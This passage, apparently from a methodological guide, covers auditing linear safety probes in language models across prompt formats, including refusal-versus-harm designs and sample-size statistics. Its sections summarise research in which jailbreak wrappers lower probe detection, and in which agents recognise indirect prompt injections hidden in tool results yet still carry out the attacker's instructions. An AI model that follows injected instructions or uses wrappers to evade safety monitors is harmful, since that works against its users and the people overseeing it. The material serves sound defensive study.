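An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the probe measures only the first coordinate, and the harmful mean minus the benign mean is (4, 0). The standard deviation is 2 in every direction, which gives the probe an AUROC of 0.92.

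A rotation of 30 degrees turns the difference into (3.46, 2). The probe still measures 3.46 of the original 4 units, or 87%, because the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87. Its AUROC falls only to 0.89.

The direction can also rotate because the model adds a difference along the second coordinate. If the difference becomes (4, 2.3), the direction again turns by 30 degrees, but the probe still measures 4 and its AUROC stays at 0.92. A probe refitted to use both coordinates would reach 0.95. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) calls directions that cannot affect any score in a set of probes "probe-invisible". A single linear probe on a model with 4,096 activation coordinates has 4,095 independent invisible directions.

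Something like this probably happened in Tsatsos's models. A probe fitted on the successor always did better than the original probe did on the base model. For Qwen2.5 14B, the old probe's AUROC rose from 0.899 on the base model to 0.926 on the chat version, but a new probe reached 0.951 on the chat version. The old probe captured about 88% of the available *d*′, so it missed some of the signal even though its AUROC had improved.

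If rotation were the only cause of loss and both classes formed equal, round clouds, the old probe would capture a share of the available *d*′ equal to the cosine of the angle. For the four distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes captured 88% to 98%. Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory because it rests on four model families and the chat models showed no consistent difference.

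The size of the rotation was therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. The rotation also wasn't specific to harm, since distillation rotated 38 directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by comparable amounts. An auditor who finds that the old and refitted directions differ should compare their AUROCs before concluding that the old probe has failed.

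Thresholds transferred less well than the ranking. At the default threshold, the false-alarm rate on OR-Bench's harmful-sounding prompts went from 29–42% in the base models to 38–68% in the distilled ones.

A probe is less likely to transfer this well across formats. Tsatsos gave each model the same raw text with no chat template, so the probe always read the same tokens. A new format often changes those tokens as well as the activations.

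### A text-only baseline

An AUROC is more impressive when the prompts are hard to separate by wording alone. Tsatsos's text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, while one based on word frequencies reached between 0.83 and 0.85 on the prompts of Lee and colleagues. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would therefore do better than the text-only classifier on XSTest but worse than the one on Lee and colleagues' prompts.

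A format test needs two such baselines. The first is a text classifier fitted on the training format and applied to the new one, like the old probe. If it does as well as the old probe, wording shared by the two formats could explain the transfer. The second is a text classifier fitted on the new format, for comparison with the refitted probe. If the two perform equally well, the refitted probe may have learned only surface cues.

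The first baseline should do badly on prompts written with lookalike letters because they contain few of the character sequences it learned. If it does, a probe that still ranks these prompts well is more convincing, unless prompt length explains the result.

### Looking for the signal at other tokens

The old direction may still work at a token that the probe doesn't read. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested for this by placing held-out harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, which add material such as role play or misleading instructions. The probes, trained on plain prompts, read the last prompt token. The table shows the percentage of prompts they flagged.

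| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The same probes flagged at least 96% of unwrapped requests from two other datasets, so the wrapper seems to cause the drop. A larger probe did not reliably help. Doda's probes first reduce each activation to 64 numbers. When this was raised to 1,024, they detected 78.0% of the wrapped requests on Llama, 87.6% on Mistral and 55.7% on OLMo.

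Doda then applied the probes at every token of the wrapped prompts that the probes had missed. Doda could locate the harmful request by matching its original text in 35% to 55% of these prompts, and in all of those, the probe's score crossed the threshold somewhere within the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

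This suggests that the signal was present at the request but not at the end of the prompt. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Doda used the highest score over several tokens. The maximum over the whole prompt flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every safe XSTest prompt. On Llama, the mean maximum score for the safe prompts was also 0.998.

The maximum token score tends to rise with the number of tokens because each token is another chance for a false alarm. If every token of a benign prompt had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 100-token prompt would be flagged 63% of the time. Real token scores are not independent, but the same problem arises.

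Doda also compared the sequence of activations across each prompt with typical sequences from harmful and benign training prompts. This method caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the probes had missed and flagged only 6% to 15% of the safe XSTest prompts. These results are better evidence that earlier tokens contain useful information.

However, none of these tests included benign requests inside the jailbreak templates, so the sequence method may have responded to the templates themselves. Doda argues that a lower threshold would not solve the problem because the probes already flagged many safe prompts, but those prompts had no wrapper. If the wrapper lowers benign scores as much as harmful ones, as in case B, a separate threshold for wrapped prompts would work.

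To test whether the signal has moved to a different position, the auditor should score harmful and benign requests at the same place in the new format, such as the last token of the request, and calculate AUROC from those scores. She could also use the average score over the request's tokens. She should record where each request begins and ends when she builds the prompt, because searching for the original text won't work once a format has encoded it.

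### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks should come first:

1. Check for an offset. Score the benign partners in the new format and compare AUROC with the training format. If AUROC and *d*′ are unchanged but detection has fallen, the scores have shifted and a new threshold should be enough.
2. Check the position. If AUROC has fallen, apply the old probe at other tokens. If it ranks the requests well at one of them, the signal still lies along the old direction and the probe was reading the wrong place.
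3. Check the direction. Refit the probe on the new format, first at the same layer and token and then at others. If it clearly beats both the old probe and the text-only baseline, information about harm is probably still available along a direction that the old probe doesn't measure.
4. Consider a loss of signal. If refitted probes do much worse than in the training format at every layer and token, the format has probably weakened the harm signal. A linear probe can still miss information that isn't arranged along a single direction, and any probe can fail if it has too few training requests.

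The auditor shouldn't start with the refitted probe. It would work well in case B, where she only needs a new threshold, so she might wrongly conclude that the direction had changed. She also needs to choose the token and layer using different requests from those used to compute the reported AUROC.

More than one check may find a problem, because a format can both lower every score and weaken the harm signal. In that case, a new threshold restores some of the lost detection, and *d*′ shows how much separation is still missing.

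## Why the test needs requests the model complied with

A refitted probe can rank requests almost perfectly in a new format without showing whether it measures harm or refusal. Suppose the auditor's model refuses all 100 harmful requests in plain chat and answers all 100 benign ones. Replacing the labels "harmful" and "benign" with "refused" and "answered" would leave the fitted weights, the AUROC and the score gap identical. She therefore can't determine which of the two the probe tracks by analyzing those scores or by adding more prompts of the same kind.

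She needs requests for which the two labels differ. The most useful are compliance cases, which are harmful requests that the model answered. Over-refusals, where the model refuses a benign request, are the opposite case.

### The four cells

The table shows the scores to expect from three idealised probes, each of which responds to only one thing.

| Request | Model's response | Harm probe | Refusal probe | Format probe |
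|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refused | High | High | Same in all four cells |
| Harmful | Answered | High | Low | Same in all four cells |
| Benign | Refused | Low | High | Same in all four cells |
| Benign | Answered | Low | Low | Same in all four cells |

A format probe's scores change only when the format changes. The harm probe and the refusal probe give matching results in the first and last rows, which are the only rows the auditor has.

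A real probe may respond to a mixture. If the effects of harm and refusal simply add up, the mean score in each cell is

mean score = *a* + *h* (if harmful) + *r* (if refused)

The auditor's refused harmful requests average +3 in plain chat and her answered benign ones average −5, so *h* + *r* = 8. Suppose she finds compliance cases that average +2. Refusal would account for 1 of the 8 points and harm for 7. If they averaged −4, refusal would account for 7 and harm for 1.

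She also needs compliance cases in the new format. In case A, the score gap fell from 8 to 2, but she can't tell from the gap alone whether *h* or *r* shrank. If the compliance cases average +2 in plain chat and 0 in the new format, *r* is 1 in both formats and *h* has fallen from 7 to 1.

Over-refusals test the assumption that the effects are additive. With *r* = 1, over-refusals should average −4 in plain chat. If they averaged +1, the assumption would be wrong, perhaps because the model had mistaken those requests for harmful ones.

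In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared three of the four cells in Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted the activations in two dimensions and drew one boundary between harmful and harmless requests and another between refused and answered ones. The boundaries were nearly perpendicular in the deeper layers, and they concluded that the model's recognition of harm and its decision to refuse are largely independent. They had no harmless requests that the model refused, so they couldn't check whether refusal looks the same for those requests. A two-dimensional plot also leaves out most of the activation.

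Even a test with all four cells can give ambiguous results, because people assign the labels "harmful" and "benign" and the model may classify a request differently. If the model refuses a question about killing a Python process because it represents the question as harmful, a probe for the model's own harm signal will give a high score, and so will a refusal probe. Scores that follow refusal in every cell could therefore come from either kind of probe. Scores that follow the harm labels, as Zhao and colleagues found at the last instruction token, are easier to interpret because a pure refusal signal would not explain them.

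### Predicting which harmful requests get an answer

Requests the model complied with also allow a test within a single format. The auditor takes only the harmful requests in the new format and calculates the probe's AUROC for separating refused requests from answered ones. These requests all share a format and a harm label, so neither can explain the result.

If refusal depends strongly on what the probe measures, this AUROC should be well above 0.5. A value of 0.9 would be good evidence that refusal in the new format is still related to the probe's signal. It would not prove that the signal causes refusal, since blunt wording, for example, might both raise the probe's score and make the model refuse.

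A value near 0.5 would support the claim, but it could also mean that the probe has become too noisy in the new format to predict anything. The auditor can check this by measuring how well the same probe separates harmful from benign requests in that format. If it still separates them well but can't predict which harmful requests the model answers, that is much better evidence that refusal depends on something else.

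### Restriction of range

An admissions test can look useless if researchers check it only on admitted students, because the applicants with low scores are missing. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it also affects tests of a probe when the model refuses nearly every harmful request.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the chance of refusal depends only on the probe score *s* and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*s* + 2))).

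| Probe score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| +5 | over 99.9% |
| +1 | 99.8% |
| −1 | 88% |
| −2 | 50% |
| −3 | 12% |

The chance of refusal varies by about one in 400 among requests that score between +1 and +5, so a test with 100 of these requests would probably find no relationship between refusal and the probe score. The relationship would be obvious among requests that score between −1 and −3. Finding no relationship among requests that the model almost always refuses is therefore weak evidence that refusal and the probe score are unrelated.

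Selecting requests by their probe score has a similar effect. Examining only the requests that a probe flagged removes the low scores, which makes it much harder to see whether the score matters.

### Which responses count as compliance

A response that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful help, so compliance needs its own definition. Lee and Kondor counted a response as compliance if it gave a disclaimer and then the harmful details, but as refusal if it stayed on topic and left out the details. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts usable harmful help as compliance even if the response then breaks off. It counts repetitive or unclear responses as neither refusal nor compliance. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* uses a broader label for harmful responses, which includes those that only begin to comply or that repeat the request.

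The choice of definition can more than triple the number of compliance cases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) had several judges score the same 520 responses to AdvBench requests from a pretrained Llama 3 8B that had received no safety training. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled 481 of them (92.5%) unsafe. GPT-4o, instructed to count any response without harmful content as a refusal, labeled 224 as refusals, which leaves 296. GPT-4o found specific, actionable harmful content in only 143 (27.5%). It is therefore best to choose the definition before looking at any probe scores.

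### Where to find compliance cases

The easiest place to find requests the model will comply with is a benchmark of harmful requests that ordinary models often fail to refuse. SORRY-Bench covers 45 categories of such requests. Han and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which complied with 58% to 81% of the requests in SORRY-Bench and 19% to 37% of the harmful requests in another benchmark, TrustLLM. Some datasets include labelled responses, but these come from other models, so the auditor has to send the requests to her own model and label its responses.

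The model also complies with many borderline requests, but these tend to be less harmful than the requests it refuses. A good harm probe should score them lower for that reason alone, which would make it look like a refusal probe. To reduce this bias, people can rate the severity of each request without seeing the response, and the auditor can then compare refused and answered requests with the same rating.

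Repeated sampling keeps both the content and the format constant. Lee and Kondor generated eight responses to each of 461 prompts on each of two models. But if a probe reads only the prompt, all eight responses share one score, so sampling can't show how the score differs between a refusal and a compliant response to the same request. It does provide a refusal rate for each request, which can be compared with the score across requests.

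If each response to a request has a 5% chance of complying, the chance that at least one of eight complies is 34%. Counting a request as answered after a single compliant response would therefore produce many compliance cases from requests that the model nearly always refuses. Eight responses to one prompt are also not independent, so Lee and Kondor resampled whole prompts when they calculated confidence intervals.

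A model that refuses less, such as a version from an earlier training stage, can comply with requests that the original refuses. But its activations also differ in other ways, so comparing probe scores between the two models mixes the effect of refusal with every other difference between them. It is safer to compare refused and answered requests within the model that refuses less, although the result may not apply to the original.

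Over-refusals can be scarce even in test sets designed to provoke them. Three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B from Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues each refused only 20 to 24 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (8.0% to 9.6%). A probe may also score these prompts highly because of their alarming words rather than anything related to refusal.

A new format can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests, as the lookalike letters used by Zhang and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor could still test whether a probe separates harmful from harmless requests among those the model refused, but with almost no answered requests, she couldn't test whether the probe's score predicts refusal.

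### Compliance cases from another topic or format

Requests the model complied with are much less useful if they differ from the refused requests in some other way. Suppose an auditor has 100 harmful requests about financial advice and 100 about violence, and the probe responds only to topic. It scores every financial request −1 and every violent one +3. The model answers 80 of the financial requests and 10 of the violent ones. The answered requests then average −0.6 and the refused ones +2.3, so the probe seems to predict refusal. Comparing refused and answered requests within each topic shows that it doesn't, because their scores are identical.

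Format can cause the same problem. If the compliance cases are jailbreaks and the refusals are plain requests, a probe that detects only format, not harm or refusal, could separate them perfectly. The same is true if the compliance cases are translated or encoded and the refusals are in plain English. A fair comparison uses the same wrapper for the requests the model refused and the requests it answered.

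The result may also apply only to that wrapper. Probes that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed transfer poorly to unseen methods. In one model studied in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Field and Casper, 2024), a linear probe was 93% accurate on methods in its training data but averaged 64% on others, where guessing gives 50%.

### A readable signal alongside unsafe behaviour

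Some of the best evidence that a model can have a safety signal and still act unsafely comes from agents. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads through a tool, such as an email. They labeled each of the agent's turns by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of whether the agent followed it. These labels separate exposure to an attack from the response to it, much as the four cells separate harm from refusal.

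The researchers fitted linear probes to eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were all absent from training. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose each model's best layer on the same test data. Even so, the models' activations clearly contained information about the injections. Attacks still succeeded in 0.4% to 24.1% of the runs where an agent encountered one.

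Dong and colleagues then examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and the probe flagged it. They used GPT-5.4 to read the agent's reasoning and next action.

| Reasoning and action in the flagged turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the risk | 196 | 31% |
| Recognised the risk but did not respond effectively | 298 | 47% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22% |

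Each label covers a single turn, and the agent may avoid or complete the attack later, so the other 78% is not an attack success rate. When a turn was labeled safe, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time, but only 47.8% of the turns from runs in which the attack failed were labeled safe. These figures imply that about 57% of the flagged turns came from runs in which the attack succeeded. The probe detected the signal in those turns, but the agent still ended up doing what the attacker wanted.

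All 634 turns scored above the probe's threshold, so this sample is weak evidence about whether a higher score makes safe behaviour more likely. In a separate, more informative comparison on Qwen3-8B, probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed had AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for probes of exposure to the attack. The success probes may partly be detecting exposure, because an attack can't succeed unless the agent encounters it. A cleaner test would compare successful and failed attacks among exposed turns only.

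The researchers also tested a defence that inserted a short warning at the start of the agent's reasoning when the probe flagged an injection. On the hardest settings, this reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the warning at every turn worked almost as well (3.6%), so the improvement doesn't show that the agent had begun to use its own exposure signal. The probe's main benefit was on ordinary tasks, where the agent completed 69.1% with the selective warning and 54.3% with the constant one.

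An agent that follows a hidden instruction differs somewhat from a chat model that answers a harmful request. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues provide a closer comparison, using three versions of Llama 3 8B. The first had no safety training, the second had learned to refuse with fixed sentences, and the third had learned to refuse by explaining the harm in each request. Llama Guard 3 labeled 92.5%, 44.6% and 35.6% of their responses to AdvBench unsafe, respectively. The researchers fitted new probes to each version, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. In all three versions, the probes separated the two sets with about 99.7% accuracy.

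This is weak evidence that the harm signal stayed the same, and the researchers warn that the probes may have learned differences in source, topic or phrasing. The models' responses offer a better test. For every version of the model, GPT-4o had labeled some responses to AdvBench as refusals and others as engaging with the request. Comparing probe scores between these two groups would keep the source constant, although topics could still differ.

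The errors of SafeSwitch, a safety system from Han and colleagues, suggest that probes and refusals sometimes fail together. SafeSwitch uses one small neural network probe to estimate the probability that a request is harmful and another to estimate the probability that the model will comply, then multiplies the two to predict an unsafe response. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each harmful SORRY-Bench request as a harmless one with the same sentence structure, to discourage the probes from learning writing style.

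The probes generally performed worse in SORRY-Bench categories where the model complied more often. They did worst on environmental crimes, financial advice and the promotion of religion. Han and colleagues think requests in such categories are more deceptive and the probes don't detect that some of them are harmful. If the model also fails to detect harm in the same requests, refusal and the probes may depend on a shared signal.

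There are other explanations. People may disagree about whether promoting a religion is harmful, and errors in predicting compliance could lower performance even if the probe for harmful requests works well. The comparison is also between categories, so it doesn't show whether probe scores predict which requests the model answers within a category.

One published error is closer to the auditor's problem. A harmful request told the model to reply in a style that replaces letters with symbols. SafeSwitch predicted that the model would comply, but the model gave no harmful response. Han and colleagues suspect that the unusual style misled the compliance probe. If so, the change of format affected the probe more than the model's behaviour.

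## How many prompts and compliance cases are enough

The auditor in the invented example counted 100 refusals to 100 harmful requests in plain chat and 98 in the new format. A standard test for a difference between the two rates gives a p-value of 0.5. This doesn't show that refusal carried over unchanged, because the test could easily have missed a real loss of four or five percentage points. A hundred prompts are plenty to show that the probe's scores fell, barely enough to rule out a five-point loss of refusal, and usually far too few to show whether the probe predicts which requests the model answers.

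### The uncertainty in one refusal rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of a refusal rate *p* from *n* independent prompts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For 98 refusals in 100, the interval is 95.3% to 100.7%. A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, and the lower end of the interval is also too high.

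The Wilson interval works better near 0% and 100%. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a model refuses 98 of 100 requests, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. The model might comply with fewer than 1% of such requests or with 7%.

When there are no compliance cases, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the compliance rate. If the true rate is *c*, the chance of seeing no compliance in *n* prompts is (1 − *c*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *c* ≈ 3/*n*. The auditor's 100 refusals in plain chat are compatible with a compliance rate of up to about 3%. To show the rate is below 1%, she would need 300 refusals in a row.

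### "Refusal transferred" as a claim of no important loss

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new treatment only has to be about as good as an old one. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain the usual solution, a non-inferiority test. An ordinary test assumes no difference, and a small study may fail to reject that assumption. A non-inferiority test assumes the new treatment is worse by at least a chosen margin, so the researcher needs enough data to reject that. To do this, the researcher calculates a confidence interval for the change and checks that its lower end is above the margin.

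Suppose the auditor chooses a margin of five points. If the true refusal rates were 100% in plain chat and 95% in the new format, she would still see at least 98 refusals in 100 about 12% of the time. Her result is therefore weak evidence against a five-point loss.

If she uses different prompts in each format, the number she needs per format is

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*m* − *p*₁ + *p*₂)²

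where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the refusal rates she expects in the old and new formats and *m* is the margin. For a one-sided 5% test, *z*_α is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the expected rates are right, *z*_β is 0.842. With 98% refusal in both formats and a margin of five points, *n* = 6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.0025, or about 97.

This formula is for the Wald test, which estimates the noise from the expected rates. *artbin* (Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues, 2023) also describes a score test, which estimates the noise as if the loss exactly equaled the margin. The table compares the two tests.

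| Expected refusal, old / new format | Margin | Prompts per format, Wald test | Prompts per format, score test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 98% | 5 points | 97 | 145 |
| 98% / 98% | 2 points | 610 | 680 |
| 98% / 97% | 5 points | 190 | 245 |
| 98% / 97% | 2 points | 3,010 | 3,150 |
| 90% / 90% | 5 points | 446 | 457 |

The larger figures are safer at high refusal rates. Marley-Zagar and colleagues recommend mistrusting such calculations when any expected count is below about five, and 97 prompts at 98% refusal should produce only about two non-refusals. An exact binomial calculation shows that if a format lowers refusal from 98% to 93%, the Wald test with 97 prompts per format would wrongly pass it nearly 8% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

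A small true drop in refusal also increases the number of prompts needed. If the true drop is one point, only one point of the two-point margin remains, and the requirement rises from about 610 prompts per format to about 3,000.

### Choosing the margin

*A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of eight percentage points among 58 trials that used a difference in proportions. That margin would usually be too wide for refusal rates. If the refusal rate falls from 98% to 90%, the model answers five times as many harmful requests, and a fall to 96% doubles the number.

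How much a given margin matters depends on the starting refusal rate. A five-point drop from 60% causes a much smaller relative increase in unrefused prompts than the same drop from a rate near 100%. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* recommends specifying the tolerable loss for each possible control-group rate before the trial. For example, the auditor could decide in advance to accept a two-point loss if plain-chat refusal is above 95% and a five-point loss if it is lower.

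The auditor should also compare every format with plain chat. Schumi and Wittes describe biocreep, in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last and the losses accumulate. If she instead compares the template with plain chat, the encoded prompt with the template, and the translated version with the encoded prompt, each comparison could stay within a five-point margin while the total loss reaches nearly 15 points.

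Careless work can make non-inferiority easier to show by hiding differences between the two groups. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a trial that accidentally gives both groups the same mixture of treatments. A judge that counts every reply in an unfamiliar format as a refusal has a similar effect, as does a model that refuses everything in the new format.

Testing the harm gap guards against indiscriminate refusal, but the sample-size calculation then includes the variances of four refusal rates instead of two. If the model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones in both formats, ruling out a five-point fall in the harm gap takes about 330 harmful and 330 benign prompts per format. With 100 prompts per group, Zhang and colleagues could detect only changes of about 15 points or more.

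### Using the same requests in both formats

The auditor sent the same requests in both formats, so she can use a paired test. For refusals, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which counts only the requests whose verdict flipped between formats. If format has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. When *k* requests flip and all go the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5^*k*.

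| Flips, all in one direction | p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.016 |

The auditor's two flips give a p-value of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found five flips between the first and last stages of Tülu's training, which just missed significance at the conventional 5% level. They found seven between Llama and Qwen on the same encoded requests, which was significant at that level. With 100 prompts and nearly constant refusal, the conclusion can depend on a single verdict.

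Pairing can also reduce the number of prompts needed for a non-inferiority test, because the formula then uses the expected share of requests that flip between formats instead of the sum of the two variances. Suppose the model answers 2% of requests in each format and 1% in both. Then 2% of requests flip, and a two-point margin requires about 310 requests instead of 610. Pairing doesn't reduce the number if the answered requests hardly overlap.

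For more complicated quantities, such as a change in the harm gap, researchers often use a paired bootstrap. They draw requests at random with replacement, keep each request's results from both conditions together, and recalculate the change. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 repetitions for the rise in Tülu's harm gap.

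If the model refuses all 100 requests, every bootstrap resample also has 100% refusal, so the bootstrap interval has a width of zero. The Wilson interval or the rule of three is a better choice in that case.

Changes in probe scores usually take fewer prompts to detect than changes in refusal, because scores are continuous. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between formats, 56 paired harmful requests are enough to detect a fall of 0.5 in the mean score with 80% power. To detect a fall of 0.5 in the score gap, the auditor needs about 110 harmful and 110 benign requests. Her actual drop of 2 in the harmful mean would be obvious with a dozen requests. So when refusal seems steady but the probe responds less, the evidence for the weaker response is usually much stronger than the evidence for steady refusal.

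### How precisely a few compliance cases measure AUROC

Let θ be the AUROC for separating refused harmful requests from answered ones. Its precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error. With *R* refused requests and *C* compliance cases, the estimate averages over *RC* pairs. A single pair has a variance of θ(1 − θ). But the pairs are not independent, because each one shares its compliance case with *R* − 1 other pairs and its refused request with *C* − 1 others. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

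SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (*R* − 1)(*Q*₁ − θ²) + (*C* − 1)(*Q*₂ − θ²)] / *RC*

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random refused requests both score higher than one random compliance case. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random refused request scores higher than two random compliance cases.

For normally distributed scores with equal variances and a true AUROC of 0.75, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are both about 0.620. Subtracting θ², or 0.5625, leaves 0.0578. With 2 compliance cases and 98 refusals,

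SE² = (0.1875 + 97 × 0.0578 + 1 × 0.0578) / 196 = 0.030

so the standard error is about 0.17. The table gives the results for other numbers, with the 95% interval for an observed AUROC of 0.75. The last column shows how many completely separate pairs, with no shared requests, would give the same precision.

| Compliance cases | Refusals | Standard error | 95% interval | Equivalent separate pairs |
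|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 0.17 | 0.41 to 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.11 | 0.53 to 0.97 | 15 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.08 | 0.59 to 0.91 | 29 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.06 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 51 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.66 to 0.84 | 80 |
| 5 | 995 | 0.11 | 0.54 to 0.96 | 16 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 0.03 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 159 |

Adding 900 refusals to five compliance cases barely improves the estimate. However many refusals there are, the standard error can't fall below about 0.24/√*C*, where *C* is the number of compliance cases. For five cases, that minimum is about 0.11.

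The intervals for two and five cases are only rough. Hanley and McNeil warn that the estimates become noticeably skewed when fewer than about five of the equivalent separate pairs would be ranked wrongly. At an AUROC of 0.75, a quarter of the pairs are ranked wrongly, so the symmetric interval needs at least 20 equivalent pairs, or about seven compliance cases in 100 prompts.

Hanley and McNeil also give a shortcut that calculates *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ from the AUROC alone. It assumes a different shape for the scores, and its result depends on which group is the positive class. With 2 compliance cases and 98 refusals, the standard error is 0.14 if refusals are the positive class and 0.20 if compliance cases are. The choice hardly matters when the groups are balanced, but the full formula is better when one group is tiny.

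Two compliance cases usually reveal almost nothing, but they can be informative if they have the two lowest probe scores among the 100 requests. If probe score and compliance were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,950, because there are 4,950 ways to choose two requests from 100. The result would be strong evidence of a relationship, provided that the auditor had planned the test in advance and the two requests weren't near-copies. It would still be poor evidence of how strong the relationship is.

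### Showing a relationship and ruling one out

Detecting a relationship takes far fewer compliance cases than measuring its strength. If the true AUROC is 0.75, about 10 compliance cases among 100 prompts give roughly an 80% chance of showing that it is above 0.5.

The auditor may instead want to argue that refusal in the new format doesn't depend on the probe's signal. An AUROC of 0.5 from ten compliance cases won't support this, because its 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.69. As with refusal rates, she needs to choose the largest relationship she is willing to ignore and then rule out anything larger. If the true AUROC is 0.5, ruling out 0.60 with 80% power takes about 50 compliance cases with very many refusals, or about 100 of each if the groups are equal.

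Medical guidance on testing a prediction model with new patients is even stricter. The rarer outcome usually limits these studies too. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events (patients with the outcome the model predicts) and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a recommendation of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and preferably more than 250 of each. Doctors may use such a model to choose treatments, so they need more than evidence that it ranks patients better than chance. The same would apply to an auditor who wants to use a probe score to predict how likely the model is to answer a request.

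### The cost of collecting compliance cases

If the model complies with 2% of harmful requests, getting 50 compliance cases takes about 2,500 prompts on average. At 20%, it takes about 250. These totals give only about an even chance of reaching 50 cases. Planning for about 3,000 and 300 prompts is better because it raises the chance above 90%.

Judging errors make the problem of a low compliance rate worse. Suppose a judge mislabels 4% of refusals as compliance. Among 2,500 prompts with 50 real compliance cases, it would produce about 98 false ones. If it also finds 48 of the real cases, about two-thirds of the apparent compliance cases are wrong. A true AUROC of 0.75 would then look like 0.58, because the false cases are ordinary refusals and score no lower than the other refusals. With a compliance rate this low, people should check every apparent compliance case and a sample of the refusals.

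Finding requests that the model answers more often therefore usually takes less work than sending thousands that it nearly always refuses. The result then applies to those more borderline requests, and the auditor has to use the same selection in both formats.

She should also decide in advance when to stop collecting prompts. She can collect them until she has 50 compliance cases, but checking the AUROC after every few cases and stopping once it becomes significant would produce too many false positives.

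### Testing the difference between formats

A probe's result can be significant in one format and not in the other even if the probe predicts refusal equally well in both. Suppose the auditor has 20 compliance cases and 80 refusals in each format, mostly from different requests. The AUROC for predicting refusal is 0.75 in plain chat (95% interval 0.63 to 0.87) and 0.62 in the new format (0.48 to 0.76). The second interval includes 0.5, but that doesn't show that the probe has stopped predicting refusal.

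But the estimate she needs is the difference, which is 0.13. When the two groups are independent, its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or

√(0.060² + 0.070²) = 0.092

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.31, so these data don't show that the relationship weakened. To detect a fall from 0.75 to 0.60 with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, she would need about 75 compliance cases and 75 refusals in each format, or about 40 compliance cases in each if she had a very large number of refusals.

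The same applies to the ordinary probe AUROC, which compares harmful requests with benign ones. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 requires about 110 harmful and 110 benign requests per format when the formats use separate requests. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 requires nearly 160 of each, because AUROC is noisier when the two groups' scores overlap more.

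Using the same requests in both formats reduces the required sample sizes if the scores are correlated. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculated sample sizes for comparing two medical tests on the same patients, starting from an AUROC of 0.80. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in AUROC required 36 to 142 patients per group, and detecting a difference of 0.02 required 909 to 3,709. For continuous scores, increasing the correlation between the tests from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the required sample size by 68%.

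A new format may change how the requests rank by probe score, which would lower the correlation between their scores in the original and new formats. The auditor can estimate this correlation from a small pilot before deciding how many requests to use.

### Prompts that are not independent

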